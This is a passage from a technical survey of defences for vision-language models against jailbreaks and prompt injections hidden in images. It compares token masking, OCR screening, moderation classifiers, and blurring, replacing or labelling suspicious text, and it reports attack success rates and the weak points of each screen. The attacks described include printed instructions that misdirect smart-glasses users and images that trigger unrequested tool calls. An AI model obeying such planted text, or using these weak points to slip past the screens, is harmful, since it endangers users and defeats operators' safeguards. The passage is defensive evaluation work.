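| Intention analysis only | 21.5 | 63.7 |
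| Intention analysis, random patches masked | 11.1 | 58.7 |
| AMIA | 10.5 | 63.0 |

Choosing patches by similarity score made almost no difference to safety, because random patches disrupted the perturbation about as well. The scores were higher or lower depending on what the model needed from the image, not on where the attack was, which is why accuracy held up better than with random patches. Most of the protection came from the intention analysis, which doesn't depend on regions.

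Masking probably does little to stop a jailbreak written as readable text in the image. A FigStep prompt refers to the words in the picture, so the patches containing them may well rank as relevant and stay visible. Injected text unrelated to the user's question would be more likely to disappear. The hotel's text in the earlier example might stay visible, though, because the user is also asking about hotels.

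AMIA adds about 14% to the running time. It also masks three patches of every image, harmful or not, which reduces accuracy more on tasks where details matter. On AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 60.2% to 56.9%.

### Masking the tokens that most influence the answer

Gradient Token Masking (GTM) does the opposite and removes what influences the target model most. In *Localization then Neutralization*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) began by replacing short runs of a perturbed image's visual tokens with zeros, one run at a time, and checking whether the attack still worked. It worked at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow ones. The attack therefore depended on a small share of the tokens, even though the perturbation covered the whole image.

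Finding those tokens by trial would take many runs, so GTM estimates their influence from gradients. It passes the image and prompt through the target model up to the last hidden layer, which holds a vector h₁ that the model uses to choose the first word of its answer. The score of visual token eⱼ is

sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖ ‖

where ‖h₁‖ is the length of the vector. The score measures how strongly a small change in the token would change that length. GTM sets the highest-scoring 5% of visual tokens to zero and lets the model answer from the rest. For a model with 256 visual tokens per image, that is about 13 tokens.

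A simpler score would use the probability of the first word. But if the attacker's answer begins with the same word as a normal one, such as "I", we learn little about the attack from that probability. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full objective would. The proof assumes that h₁ would have to move in roughly the direction it already points to produce the rest of the attacker's answer, and it isn't clear why that should hold in general. In the test where the first words matched, GTM left the attack with a success rate of 24.55%, compared with 30.91% for the simpler score. Both scores reduced it to 0.91% when the first words differed.

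The main tests used several kinds of perturbation attack. VMA and ImgHijack resemble true prompt injections because they make the model do what an attacker wants, such as leaking the user's text or printing a chosen sentence. BAP, UMK and JPS are jailbreaks that alter the image and the typed prompt together.

| Attack | Success rate without GTM (%) | With GTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL | 90.5 | 0.0 |
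| VMA on Phi-3-Vision | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| ImgHijack, chosen sentence, patch in a fixed place | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ImgHijack, chosen sentence, patch in varying places | 48.2 | 13.6 |
| BAP | 30.9 | 20.9 |
| UMK | 98.2 | 24.6 |
| JPS | 99.1 | 10.0 |

GTM reduced the success rates of jailbreaks that perturbed only the image from 68–97% to below 1%, and to at most 6% when the attacker used stronger optimisation methods. It was less effective against the three attacks that also changed the prompt, presumably because removing visual tokens leaves the altered text in place.

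The defence raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and hardly changed scores on MM-Vet, a general test of VLM abilities. GTM also leaves the rest of the input unchanged, so the model can still do what the user asked.

None of these attacks used readable text, and GTM may not work against attacks that do. If a user asks for the total on a receipt, the tokens containing the total and those containing a planted instruction next to it would probably both influence the answer strongly, so the gradient can't be used to decide which to remove.

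GTM also needs gradients from inside the target model and a way to edit its visual tokens. An operator has both when running an open model, but not when using GPT-4o through an API. Computing the scores on an open substitute would have the same problem as DefenSee's heatmap, because the substitute may rely on different parts of the image than the target does. Zhang, Ma and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such an attacker might try to spread the perturbation's influence over far more than 5% of the tokens.

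## Reading the text in the image

DefenSee's third analysis transcribes the words in an image so that a filter or a language model can check them like any other text. The cut-out and the heatmap don't capture what those words mean. Typography accounted for nearly all of the increase in attack success on LLaVA in MM-SafetyBench, so this analysis should matter a great deal.

A screen that uses OCR works in four steps:

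1. Find the regions that contain text. The output is a list of boxes with their positions.
2. Recognise the characters in each box. The output is one string per box.
3. Join the strings in reading order. The output is a single passage.
4. Judge the passage together with the user's prompt. The output is a score or a decision.

### From pixels to a passage of text

*PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current family of OCR models from the Chinese company Baidu. For each location in the image, the detector estimates the probability that it belongs to text and a threshold, which can vary across the image. Locations whose probability exceeds their threshold form connected areas, and the system draws a box around each area.

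The detector can miss text, split one line into two boxes, or put two unrelated pieces of text in the same box. Small images make this worse. When the team resized 600 test images, the largest model's detection score fell from 89.7% at the original size to 85.0% at half size and 76.3% at about a third. A screening step that shrinks images to save time will therefore miss some text.

That score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). As with the foreground mask, recall matters most for screening, but it can't be calculated from the harmonic mean alone. For example, the largest model's average of 86.2% across all kinds of scene is consistent with any recall from 76% to 100%.

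In the second step, the system crops each box and scales it to a height of 48 pixels. The network converts the crop into a left-to-right row of vectors and gives each position a probability for every character and for a blank. Finally, the system merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so "SS–TOO–P", where "–" marks a blank, becomes "STOP". It keeps a real double letter if the network puts a blank between the two.

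Recognition is much less reliable for characters that look alike. The largest model scored 94.1% on printed English but 64.9% on a set of easily confused characters. Recognition also depends on how tightly the detector drew the box. When the team loosened the crops step by step, the model's reading stayed the same for only 75.3% of samples, up from 54.8% for the larger model in the previous generation, PP-OCRv5.

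How much a misread character matters depends on what judges the text. If a text reader got each character right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it would read a 50-character phrase without error only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A language model would still understand most of the phrases with errors, but a list of forbidden words might miss them.

Sorting the boxes from top to bottom and from left to right is usually enough to join the strings in a single paragraph, but it can mix up separate blocks of text. If a shop door has two notices side by side, "Deliveries / ring the bell" and "Closed on / Mondays", reading straight across gives "Deliveries closed on ring the bell Mondays". In the same way, a wrong order can scramble a harmful request or create a suspicious phrase that nobody wrote.

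VLMs make a related mistake. OpenAI's outside testers found that the first version of GPT-4 to accept images sometimes merged two neighbouring labels in a scientific figure into a term that doesn't exist, according to the company's safety report, *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023).

### How the errors add up

Assume that a screen finds 95% of harmful texts, reads 90% of them correctly, and judges 90% correctly. If the errors are independent, the screen catches

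0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the harmful texts. Out of 100, it never finds 5, misreads between 9 and 10, and misjudges between 8 and 9. Nearly a quarter get through although no step fails more than one time in ten. If the joining step also succeeds 95% of the time, the total falls to 73%.

A perfect detector would raise the 77% only to 81%, while a perfect judge would raise it to 85.5%. Measuring each step is therefore worthwhile before deciding which to improve.

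The 77% figure assumes that the three steps fail independently. If a tester measured the three rates separately on the same texts, the true total could be anywhere from 75%, where every text fails at most one step, to 90%, where the failures overlap as much as possible. Small or faint text is probably hard both to find and to read, which would put the total for ordinary images above 77%. However, attackers can choose text on which a step tends to fail, so rates measured on ordinary images may be a poor guide to how a screen performs against attacks.

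Text that gets past the screen doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack, since the target model may also fail to read it or may refuse the request. The screen's 23% miss rate is therefore not an attack success rate.

### Three kinds of reader

A screen can use a dedicated OCR engine such as PP-OCRv6, a general VLM told to transcribe the text, or a captioning model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the first two on Baidu's own test images. In the table, the locating column gives the harmonic mean described above, and the reading columns give recognition accuracy. The last column gives the share of correct outputs in a test of whether the model adds text that isn't in the image. All figures are percentages.

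| Model | Locating, all scenes | Reading, all scenes | Reading, general scenes | Reading, handwritten English | No invented text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv6, largest | 86.2 | 83.2 | 87.5 | 67.8 | 93.2 |
| PP-OCRv6, smallest | 80.6 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38.3 | 74.9 | 82.5 | 73.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46.8 | 71.4 | 74.6 | 73.0 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.6 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

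The dedicated engine did better overall, even though its largest version has 34.5 million parameters and Qwen3-VL has roughly 235 billion. But Baidu built both the engine and the benchmark, and the team had chosen training data to cover many of these kinds of scene, so I would not put much weight on a gap of a few points. The two best VLMs were also ahead on handwritten English.

A VLM can read a sign correctly and still get a low locating score, because the score penalises a poorly drawn box. A poor box hardly matters if the screen only has to refuse, but it matters a lot if the screen has to cover the text. For this reason, *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), a defence against misleading text, uses the target VLM to read the words and a separate component to locate them.

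The 90% in the worked example is realistic for clean print but optimistic for harder material. On this benchmark, the largest PP-OCRv6 model scored 82.5% on screen displays and 71.2% on artistic lettering. Scores are improving quickly, though. *PP-OCRv5* (2026) reports 80.1%, up from 53.0% for the previous version, also on an in-house benchmark.

Speed is not a major obstacle. The largest PP-OCRv6 model takes 0.29 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card and 1.4 seconds on a server processor with suitable software. The smallest takes 0.13 seconds on the graphics card and 0.20 seconds on the processor.

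A VLM may also follow the text in an image instead of copying it, a weakness that accuracy tests don't measure. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions in real rooms and photographed them with smart glasses. Text telling the model to stop analysing the scene succeeded in every test on Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in only 4% of tests on GPT-4o-mini. The models were asked to describe a scene, and they might be less likely to follow the printed instructions if explicitly told to transcribe them. An OCR engine that only maps pixels to characters can't follow instructions in the text it reads.

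Wang and colleagues chose the third kind of reader, BLIP-2, for DefenSee. Developed by Salesforce Research, BLIP-2 connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small network called a Q-Former. People mostly use it to caption images and answer questions about them. It generates text from a condensed version of the image, so it can paraphrase or leave out words. For example, it could accurately caption an image "A sign with writing on it" without transcribing any of the writing.

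DefenSee's tests measure whether an attack succeeded against the whole system, not how many words BLIP-2 read correctly. The black-on-white phrases in MM-SafetyBench are also among the easiest text to read, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well BLIP-2 would read a crowded screenshot or a street scene. The rest of DefenSee needs only a string of text from this module, so an operator could replace BLIP-2 with a dedicated text-reading engine without redesigning anything else.

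### Judging the extracted text

The simplest way to judge the extracted text is to check it against a list of forbidden words and phrases. This is fast, and an operator can see exactly why the check blocked something. But it misses synonyms and words that were misread from the image, and it ignores context.

A moderation classifier is a model trained to score text for categories of harm. OpenAI offers a free one built on GPT-4o, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. For each category, such as violence or self-harm, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag.

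The accuracy of OpenAI's moderation classifier varies by category. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On text, the classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence, 0.747 for "illicit" content, and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. "Illicit" content means advice on how to commit illegal acts, which many jailbreaks ask for. Comparisons between categories are rough because the measure also depends on how common each kind of content is in the test data. OpenAI ran these tests in 2024 on ordinary text, and garbled OCR output may well be harder to classify.

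Scoring text with a language model is more flexible, because the operator can describe in words what to look for. Li, Wang and colleagues find text with the OCR program EasyOCR, then have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, rate each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction. Their system treats any piece rated above 0.7 as an attack and blurs it. Rating each piece separately lets the system blur one sign and leave the next, but an instruction split between two pieces could get two low scores.

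DefenSee uses the target model as the judge, and its template assigns the model the role of a security auditor. The model also receives the image descriptions and the user's prompt, so it has much more context than the other judges. But the template moves any instruction in the image into the typed prompt, where the model may be more likely to follow it, and only a short label saying that the text came from OCR separates it from the rest of the template.

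Text in an image needs to be read together with the typed prompt, because a harmless phrase can complete a harmful request. Suppose an image contains only the words "my neighbour's email account" and the prompt is "How do I get into this without the password?" The words in the image are harmless, and the prompt alone could come from someone locked out of their own account. Together they show that the user wants to break into someone else's. The questions in MM-SafetyBench split harmful requests between image and prompt in much the same way.

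The prompt also helps a judge decide which text matters. Lu and colleagues edited the inserted text in 1,810 image–question pairs and found that its relevance to the question largely determined whether it swayed the answer. They studied text that misleads a model about what a picture shows, such as the colour of a cloth, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that a judge that doesn't see the prompt lacks some of the most useful information.

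Context matters just as much for avoiding false alarms. A parent may send a photograph of a bottle labelled "Toxic if swallowed" and ask what to do after a child drank some. A keyword list that contains "toxic" would block this urgent question. Another user might want a translation of a threat on a protester's placard in a news photograph. A classifier that receives only the extracted words can't distinguish a person making the threat from a person asking about it.

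Prompt injection is similarly hard to detect because harmless instructions are common. "Push to open" and "Do not enter" are commands meant for people rather than an AI model. A scorer has to work out whom the text is intended for, and a sign such as "Exit to the left" could be a real direction or a planted one.

OpenAI's moderation guide includes an example of a classifier responding to subject matter, in which a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The guide also warns that a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful content, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than block content automatically.

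### OCR screening in deployed systems

Companies were screening text in images before most of this research appeared. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI describes the risk that users could get around the filters on typed text by writing a forbidden question in an image. As one countermeasure, it extracted text from images with an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for that text, in addition to checking the typed prompt.

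OpenAI tested the launch system on screenshots of harmful requests and reached its internal target of refusing all of them. It credits safety training and its refusal system together, so the result doesn't show how much the OCR check contributed.

According to the same system card, putting part of a jailbreak's reasoning into an image makes text-based searches for jailbreaks infeasible, so the defence depends on the model's own vision. To handle requests that are harmful only when text and image are combined, OpenAI trained the model on examples in which images replaced the most harmful phrases. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal evaluation.

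The OCR step still matters for developers who use OpenAI's moderation classifier today. The classifier checks images only for violence, self-harm and sexual content that does not involve minors. Hate, harassment and illicit advice are text-only categories, in which an image sent without text scores 0. A photograph of a typed request for illegal advice would therefore score 0 for "illicit". OpenAI's guide describes no built-in OCR step, so a developer who wants to check such a request has to extract the words first and submit them as text.

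In an early preview of image filters for its screening service, Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon Web Services (AWS) applied the misconduct and prompt attack categories only to text. AWS later extended image filtering to all six categories, including those two (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). Detecting a prompt attack in an image presumably requires reading the words in it, either with OCR or with a model that classifies the image directly.

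Microsoft reports that some organisations extract the text from images and moderate it in-house before they send anything to a vision model, which also saves them the cost of processing images they would reject. When a developer turns on the enableOcr setting in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, the service runs OCR and analyses the detected text and the image together, which Microsoft says can preserve context.

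The service also accepts separate text alongside the image. A developer could use this field for the user's prompt, which would bring the check close to the joint judgement that DefenSee attempts. But the field holds at most 1,000 characters, so the developer would have to shorten or split a long prompt, and a request spread across several parts could again look harmless.

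## Blurring, replacing or labelling suspicious text

A screen that finds suspicious text can let the target model carry on with the user's task instead of refusing the whole input. It can blur the text until the model can't read it, replace it with other words, or leave the image unchanged and tell the model not to obey the text. In a false alarm, blurring destroys harmless information, while labelling the text as untrusted probably does little damage.

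### Blurring only the hostile text

TaCo-Guard, the smart-glasses defence from the previous section, blurs only the text that a small language model rates as likely to be hostile. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on 12 VLMs, using photographs of planted instructions with six aims. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with TaCo-Guard. The averages are calculated from the team's results for each model.

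| Aim of the planted text | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model refuse to describe the scene | 34 → 4 | 100 → 15 |
| Give the wrong direction to an exit | 37 → 3 | 100 → 12 |
| Overlook a hazard such as stairs | 49 → 8 | 100 → 15 |
| Describe a person negatively | 25 → 3 | 69 → 4 |
| Describe an event negatively | 12 → 2 | 8 → 0 |
| Use offensive language | 7 → 0 | 27 → 0 |

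The drop is large on nearly every model that was vulnerable to begin with. In 24 of the 72 combinations of model and aim, the attack never worked even without a defence, which lowers both averages.

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each one probably comes from only about 26 images. Qwen3-VL's 15% would then be 4 images out of 26, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 34%. Even 0 out of 26 is compatible with a true rate of about 11%.

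TaCo-Guard makes the same edits whichever model receives the image, so any text it misses should reach all 12 models. On the hazard photographs, Claude Sonnet still gave the attacker's answer in about 6 of 26 cases, the most of any model. TaCo-Guard may have left readable text in at least that many photographs, or Sonnet may have misjudged some of the staircases without being influenced by the text. We can't tell which, because the team doesn't report an error rate for the same scenes without planted text.

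Li, Wang and colleagues write that TaCo-Guard has little effect on ordinary use because it blurs selectively, but they give no figures for this. A proper test would use photographs full of genuine signs, count how many the system blurs and check whether the model's answers get worse. A blind user of smart glasses who asks whether it is safe to go on could be hurt by a blurred "Do not enter" sign as easily as by a planted "The path is clear". The team describes its defences as prototypes with preliminary evaluations, which seems right.

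### Blurring all the text

A simpler screen skips the rating and blurs every piece of text it finds. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dyslexify* as a baseline for their own defence. They worked with CLIP models, which map images and short texts into the same vector space and classify a picture by finding the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. Pasting a wrong label onto the picture can shift the result towards that label.

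Their own defence, Dyslexify, changes the model. It looks for attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image, that specialise in text:

1. Add text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and measure what share of each head's attention to the image goes to that place.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Go down the ranking and stop each head from writing to the vector that summarises the whole image, keeping the change only if accuracy on attacked images improves.
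4. Stop before accuracy on clean images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

This switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model. The baseline instead detected text with PaddleOCR and strongly blurred the area inside each box. The table compares their accuracy in percent on photographs from 100 classes. The attacked version of each photograph has a wrong class name at a random position.

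| CLIP model | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring beat Dyslexify on all five models. On average it restored about 85% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and it changed accuracy on clean photographs by less than 0.3 points.

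However, recognising the objects in these photographs doesn't require reading, so removing text appears almost harmless in this test. Hufe and colleagues also measured how Dyslexify affects reading. When models had to identify cropped words from a short list of candidates, it lowered their accuracy by 12 to 31 points, depending on the model. They didn't try the blur on that test, but a screen that blurs all the text it finds would presumably do at least as badly.

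Some applications can do without text. When Hufe and colleagues added labels to photographs of skin lesions, the accuracy of a medical CLIP model on one melanoma dataset fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. A doctor who sends in a picture of a mole doesn't need the model to read, so an operator could blur all text in such pictures without worrying about false alarms.

Dyslexify requires the operator to change the model only once, with no extra processing for each image. But it needs access to the model's weights, and it protects only the summary vector. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, also use the vectors of individual image patches, and Hufe and colleagues warn that these can still carry information about the text. Editing the image therefore looks like the better choice for a VLM, especially a rented one.

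### Editing the image before the model encodes it

*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) suggests that ignoring the tokens that cover suspicious text, once the VLM has encoded the image, is not enough. The researchers gave a VLM documents containing a planted command, sometimes as text and sometimes as page images. They stopped every other position from attending to the command's positions in all 36 layers of the language model. This stopped the model from carrying out the command in the text version but made hardly any difference in the image version, where only blocking the whole page worked.

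This happens because the vision encoder mixes information from across the page, so the command spreads to visual tokens covering other parts of the page before the language model receives them. Screens that remove text at the pixel level avoid this problem because the command never reaches the encoder. The result also adds to the doubts about using Gradient Token Masking on readable text, since zeroing a few tokens could leave usable copies of the command in others.

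Li, Wang and colleagues tried a method that edits the tokens but could in principle reach such copies. It encodes both the original image and the version that TaCo-Guard has blurred, compares the two token by token, and moves any token that differs a lot towards its value in the blurred version, wherever it is in the image. With planted directions to an exit, this reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 and from 3.8% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same rates that blurring alone achieved. The extra step is meant to keep more of the useful visual detail, but the team didn't measure whether it does.

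### Replacing the text with something irrelevant

Lu and colleagues began work on QuISE, their defence against misleading text, by testing which kind of edit helps most. They edited only the misleading text planted in 600 images, each paired with a multiple-choice question about the picture. Five edits changed the text's appearance but kept its wording: blurring it, lowering its contrast, changing its font, rotating it slightly and reducing its resolution. The other five changed or removed its meaning: replacing it with a more abstract word, replacing it with nonsense letters, swapping 40% of its characters for symbols, deleting it and covering it with the background colour.

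Averaged over two VLMs, accuracy was 88.92% on clean images and 57.08% under attack. Changes of appearance raised accuracy under attack to 64.64%, recovering about a quarter of the loss, and changes of meaning raised it to 86.57%, recovering more than nine tenths.

Deleting the text would be the obvious next step, but it also deletes text that the user is asking about. QuISE is designed to protect such text without first deciding whether the image is under attack:

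1. The target VLM reads the text in the image, and PP-OCRv6 locates it.
2. The VLM picks out the pieces of text that could influence its answer to the user's question. If there are none, QuISE keeps the answer to the original image.
3. For each piece, the VLM checks candidate replacements against the question and against a copy of the image without the text. QuISE keeps two replacements that are irrelevant to both and differ in meaning.
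4. QuISE makes two edited copies of the image, one with each set of replacements.
5. The VLM answers the question for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer to the original image.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue cloth, somebody has added the word "red", and the user asks what colour the cloth is. One copy might have "theory" in place of "red", and the other "method". The model answers "blue" for both copies, so QuISE returns "blue". If the user instead asks for the price on a label, and the price has been replaced in both copies, the model can't see it. The model will probably give two different answers or none, so QuISE goes back to the original image, where the price is still legible.

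The main test used 8,558 attacked images per model. Lu and colleagues compared QuISE with a prompt that tells the model to inspect the image for suspicious text before answering. The recovery rate is how often QuISE corrected an answer that the attack had turned from right to wrong. The harm rate is how often an answer that was right despite the attack became wrong with QuISE. All figures are percentages.

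| Target model | Accuracy under attack | With the inspection prompt | With QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

More than half of these images come from SELF, the test set with by far the most effective attacks. On SELF, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 17.1% to 63.7%. On photographs of real handwritten or printed labels in another test set, SCAM, it raised the same model's accuracy from 89.7% to 98.6%. A different mix of attacks would change the averages considerably.

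The harm rate of about 1% applies to questions about what a picture shows, not to questions that can only be answered by reading its text. Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 of these reading questions separately, on clean images. The table shows how much of its normal score Qwen2.5-VL kept on them under different rules for accepting an edited answer, alongside the recovery rate under attack.

| Rule | Recovery rate (%) | Reading score kept (%) |
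|---|---|---|
| One edited copy, always accepted | 76.5 | 40.5 |
| Two copies that must agree (QuISE) | 73.9 | 80.5 |
| Three copies, at least two must agree | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| Three copies that must all agree | 72.4 | 83.2 |

Requiring agreement doubles the share of the reading score that is kept and lowers recovery by less than three points. QuISE still loses about a fifth of the reading score. Presumably the model sometimes guesses from the rest of the picture and makes the same wrong guess twice, for example by naming a drink from the shape and colour of its can. On clean pictures where the text doesn't matter, QuISE changed no correct answers to wrong ones in 9,006 predictions across three models.

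QuISE has a bigger problem as a defence against prompt injection, a use Lu and colleagues didn't test. The agreement rule works for short answers such as "blue". But if a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model will almost never write the same summary word for word from two edited copies, so QuISE would return the answer to the original image, which still contains the planted instruction. Comparing the two summaries by meaning might help. But whenever the rule finds no agreement, QuISE still falls back on the unprotected answer, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wrong colour and much less so if the model can send emails.

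QuISE also relies on the target VLM to identify which text might influence it. A planted instruction could interfere with that step, because the model has to read the instruction to make the selection. The defence is fairly slow because it needs up to three answers instead of one, plus further calls to read the text, select the relevant pieces and check the replacements.

### Labelling the text and leaving the image alone

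A screen can also give the target model the extracted text with a note on how far to trust it. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this against prompt injection. The user asks an ordinary question about a scanned document, and a line of text planted in the image is meant to make the model call a software tool the user never asked for. An attack succeeds only if the model makes the exact call the attacker chose, with all the right details. The team ran 100 tasks on each of three commercial models.

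In every version, GPT-5-mini reads the text first, and the target model still receives the complete image:

- Filtered: GPT-5-mini leaves out anything it takes for an injection, and the target model gets the cleaned text along with the image.
- Filtered with a warning: the target model also gets a notice not to follow instructions that appear only in the image and not in the cleaned text.
- Unfiltered with markers: the target model gets all the text, with a notice before and after it that the text is untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions in it.

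The table gives the attack success rates in percent, and those for a plain system prompt with an instruction to treat text in images as data.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| System prompt only | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Filtered | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered with a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Unfiltered with markers | 21 | 6 | 5 |

Filtering alone is the weakest of the three on every model, probably because the planted line is still in the image. The model gets a safe version of the text, but nothing indicates that it should use that version instead. Adding the warning helps a lot on Claude and Gemini but not much on GPT-5.5.

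It is less obvious why the unfiltered text does as well as or better than the filtered text with a warning. The markers enclose the hostile line itself, which may help the model match it to the line in the image and not follow it. With filtered text, the model has to detect that a line in the image is missing from the transcript. This explanation is only a guess, because the wording of the notices also differs. With 100 tasks per cell, the gap between 3% and 6% on Claude could easily be chance.

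It is also unclear how much the OCR step contributes. On GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the plain system prompt, which needs no OCR, does about as well as filtering with a warning. The team didn't test the markers' wording as a plain prompt without the transcript, which would be worth doing before paying for a second model to read every image.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of these defences. They refined the planted text against each undefended model and then reused the same images. Before they tuned the text to each model's responses, the attack succeeded in only 6% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Afterwards it succeeded in 47% on both. A 6% success rate with a defence in place is therefore about what an attacker gets from the undefended Claude without any tuning. An attacker who tuned the text against the defended system might bring the rate back up, so I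 would treat the figures in the table as lower bounds for that case.

The team also gives no figures for how the notices affect answers to ordinary questions about documents. Labelling should harm these answers less than blurring does, because it leaves the image untouched. But some documents consist of instructions, and a user who asks for help filling in a form wants the model to take "Use block capitals" seriously.

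The image's position in the conversation may also act as a label. In these tests, the image was part of the user's message. Chen, Tsai and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker if the image arrives as tool output, because developers train models to give tool output less authority than user messages, but they haven't tested this.

### How strong a blur has to be

The results on blurring seem to conflict. It worked very well for Hufe and colleagues and for Li, Wang and colleagues, but it was one of the changes in appearance that together did little for Lu and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the strength of the blur. Hufe and colleagues wanted to make the text unreadable, while Lu and colleagues wanted to keep it readable, so they used a mild blur and mixed the result with the sharp original.

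Balakrishnan and colleagues tested Gaussian blur at two strengths on the same jailbreak images, which contained text 20 pixels high. The strength is the blur's standard deviation σ, which describes how far it spreads each pixel. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No blur | Moderate blur (σ = 2) | Heavy blur (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 0.7 |
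| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4 | 38.3 | 25.2 |

The moderate blur hardly helped, while the heavy one cut the rates by between 42% and 96%. The mathematics of blurring explains why the effect sets in so suddenly. If a pattern of dark and light strokes repeats every p pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by

exp(−2π²σ² / p²)

With strokes 10 pixels apart, a blur of σ = 2 leaves 45% of the contrast, and the text is still easy to read. A blur of σ = 5 leaves 0.7%. For black text on white, that is about 2 brightness levels out of 255, close to what rounding alone would produce. But if the letters are four times as large, the same σ = 5 blur leaves 73% of the contrast. A screen has to scale the blur to the size of the text, because any fixed setting will fail on large enough text.

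How much blur is needed also depends on the model. Chen, Tsai and colleagues halved the resolution of their attack images and scaled them back up, which blurs the whole image slightly. The attack success rate fell from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5, but only from 47% to 25% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also read small lettering best. At the smallest size tested, the attack still succeeded in 76% of cases on Gemini, compared with 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5.

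Models are also getting better at reading blurred text. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained a VLM on 8,398 samples from real videos to read text that motion blur or low resolution had made illegible. It matched much larger models overall and beat them on text up to 20 pixels high. A blur that makes text unreadable to one model may therefore not work on its successor, so an operator would have to test the blur again with every upgrade. Checking the blurred image with an OCR engine isn't enough, because the target model may read damaged text better than the engine does and can use context to guess the rest.

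Covering the text with a plain colour avoids the problem because it leaves no text for a model to read. Lu and colleagues tested this as one of their changes of meaning. A plain patch loses hardly any more information than a blur strong enough to be safe, which leaves little more than the region's average colour.

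## From image regions to a decision

At this point, DefenSee has a heatmap, a cut-out and extracted text. GPT-4o describes the two pictures, and the target model then refuses or answers.

### Two inputs, from description to answer

An invented example of a harmless input is a photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board next to half an onion, with the question of how to sharpen the knife. Wang and colleagues provide a harmful example, in which the image contains only a short phrase about spreading malicious software and the typed prompt is a request for practical ways to carry out the activity in the picture.

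DefenSee's prompt template has four slots. The table shows what they might contain, with invented descriptions.

| Slot | Harmless input | Harmful input |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the image | The knife maker's name | The phrase about malicious software |
| Description of the heatmap | Red zones: a steel blade. Blue zones: a wooden board, half an onion | Red zones: the printed phrase. Blue zones: blank background |
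| "Further information", which describes the cut-out | A knife with a black handle | The same phrase, or a blank picture |
| User's request | How to sharpen the knife | How to carry out the activity in the picture |

The prompt first gives the target model the role of a security auditor. The four slots come next, followed by an instruction to give a fixed refusal if the request "could imply or elicit any harmful, illegal, or policy-violating content". The last line is an instruction to carry out the request safely.

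Nothing about the knife suggests harm, so the model should explain how to sharpen it. But if the criterion is whether an answer "could" help someone do harm, almost any advice about knives meets it. The description of the cut-out also omits the onion, which makes the knife seem slightly more sinister, though the heatmap description still mentions the onion.

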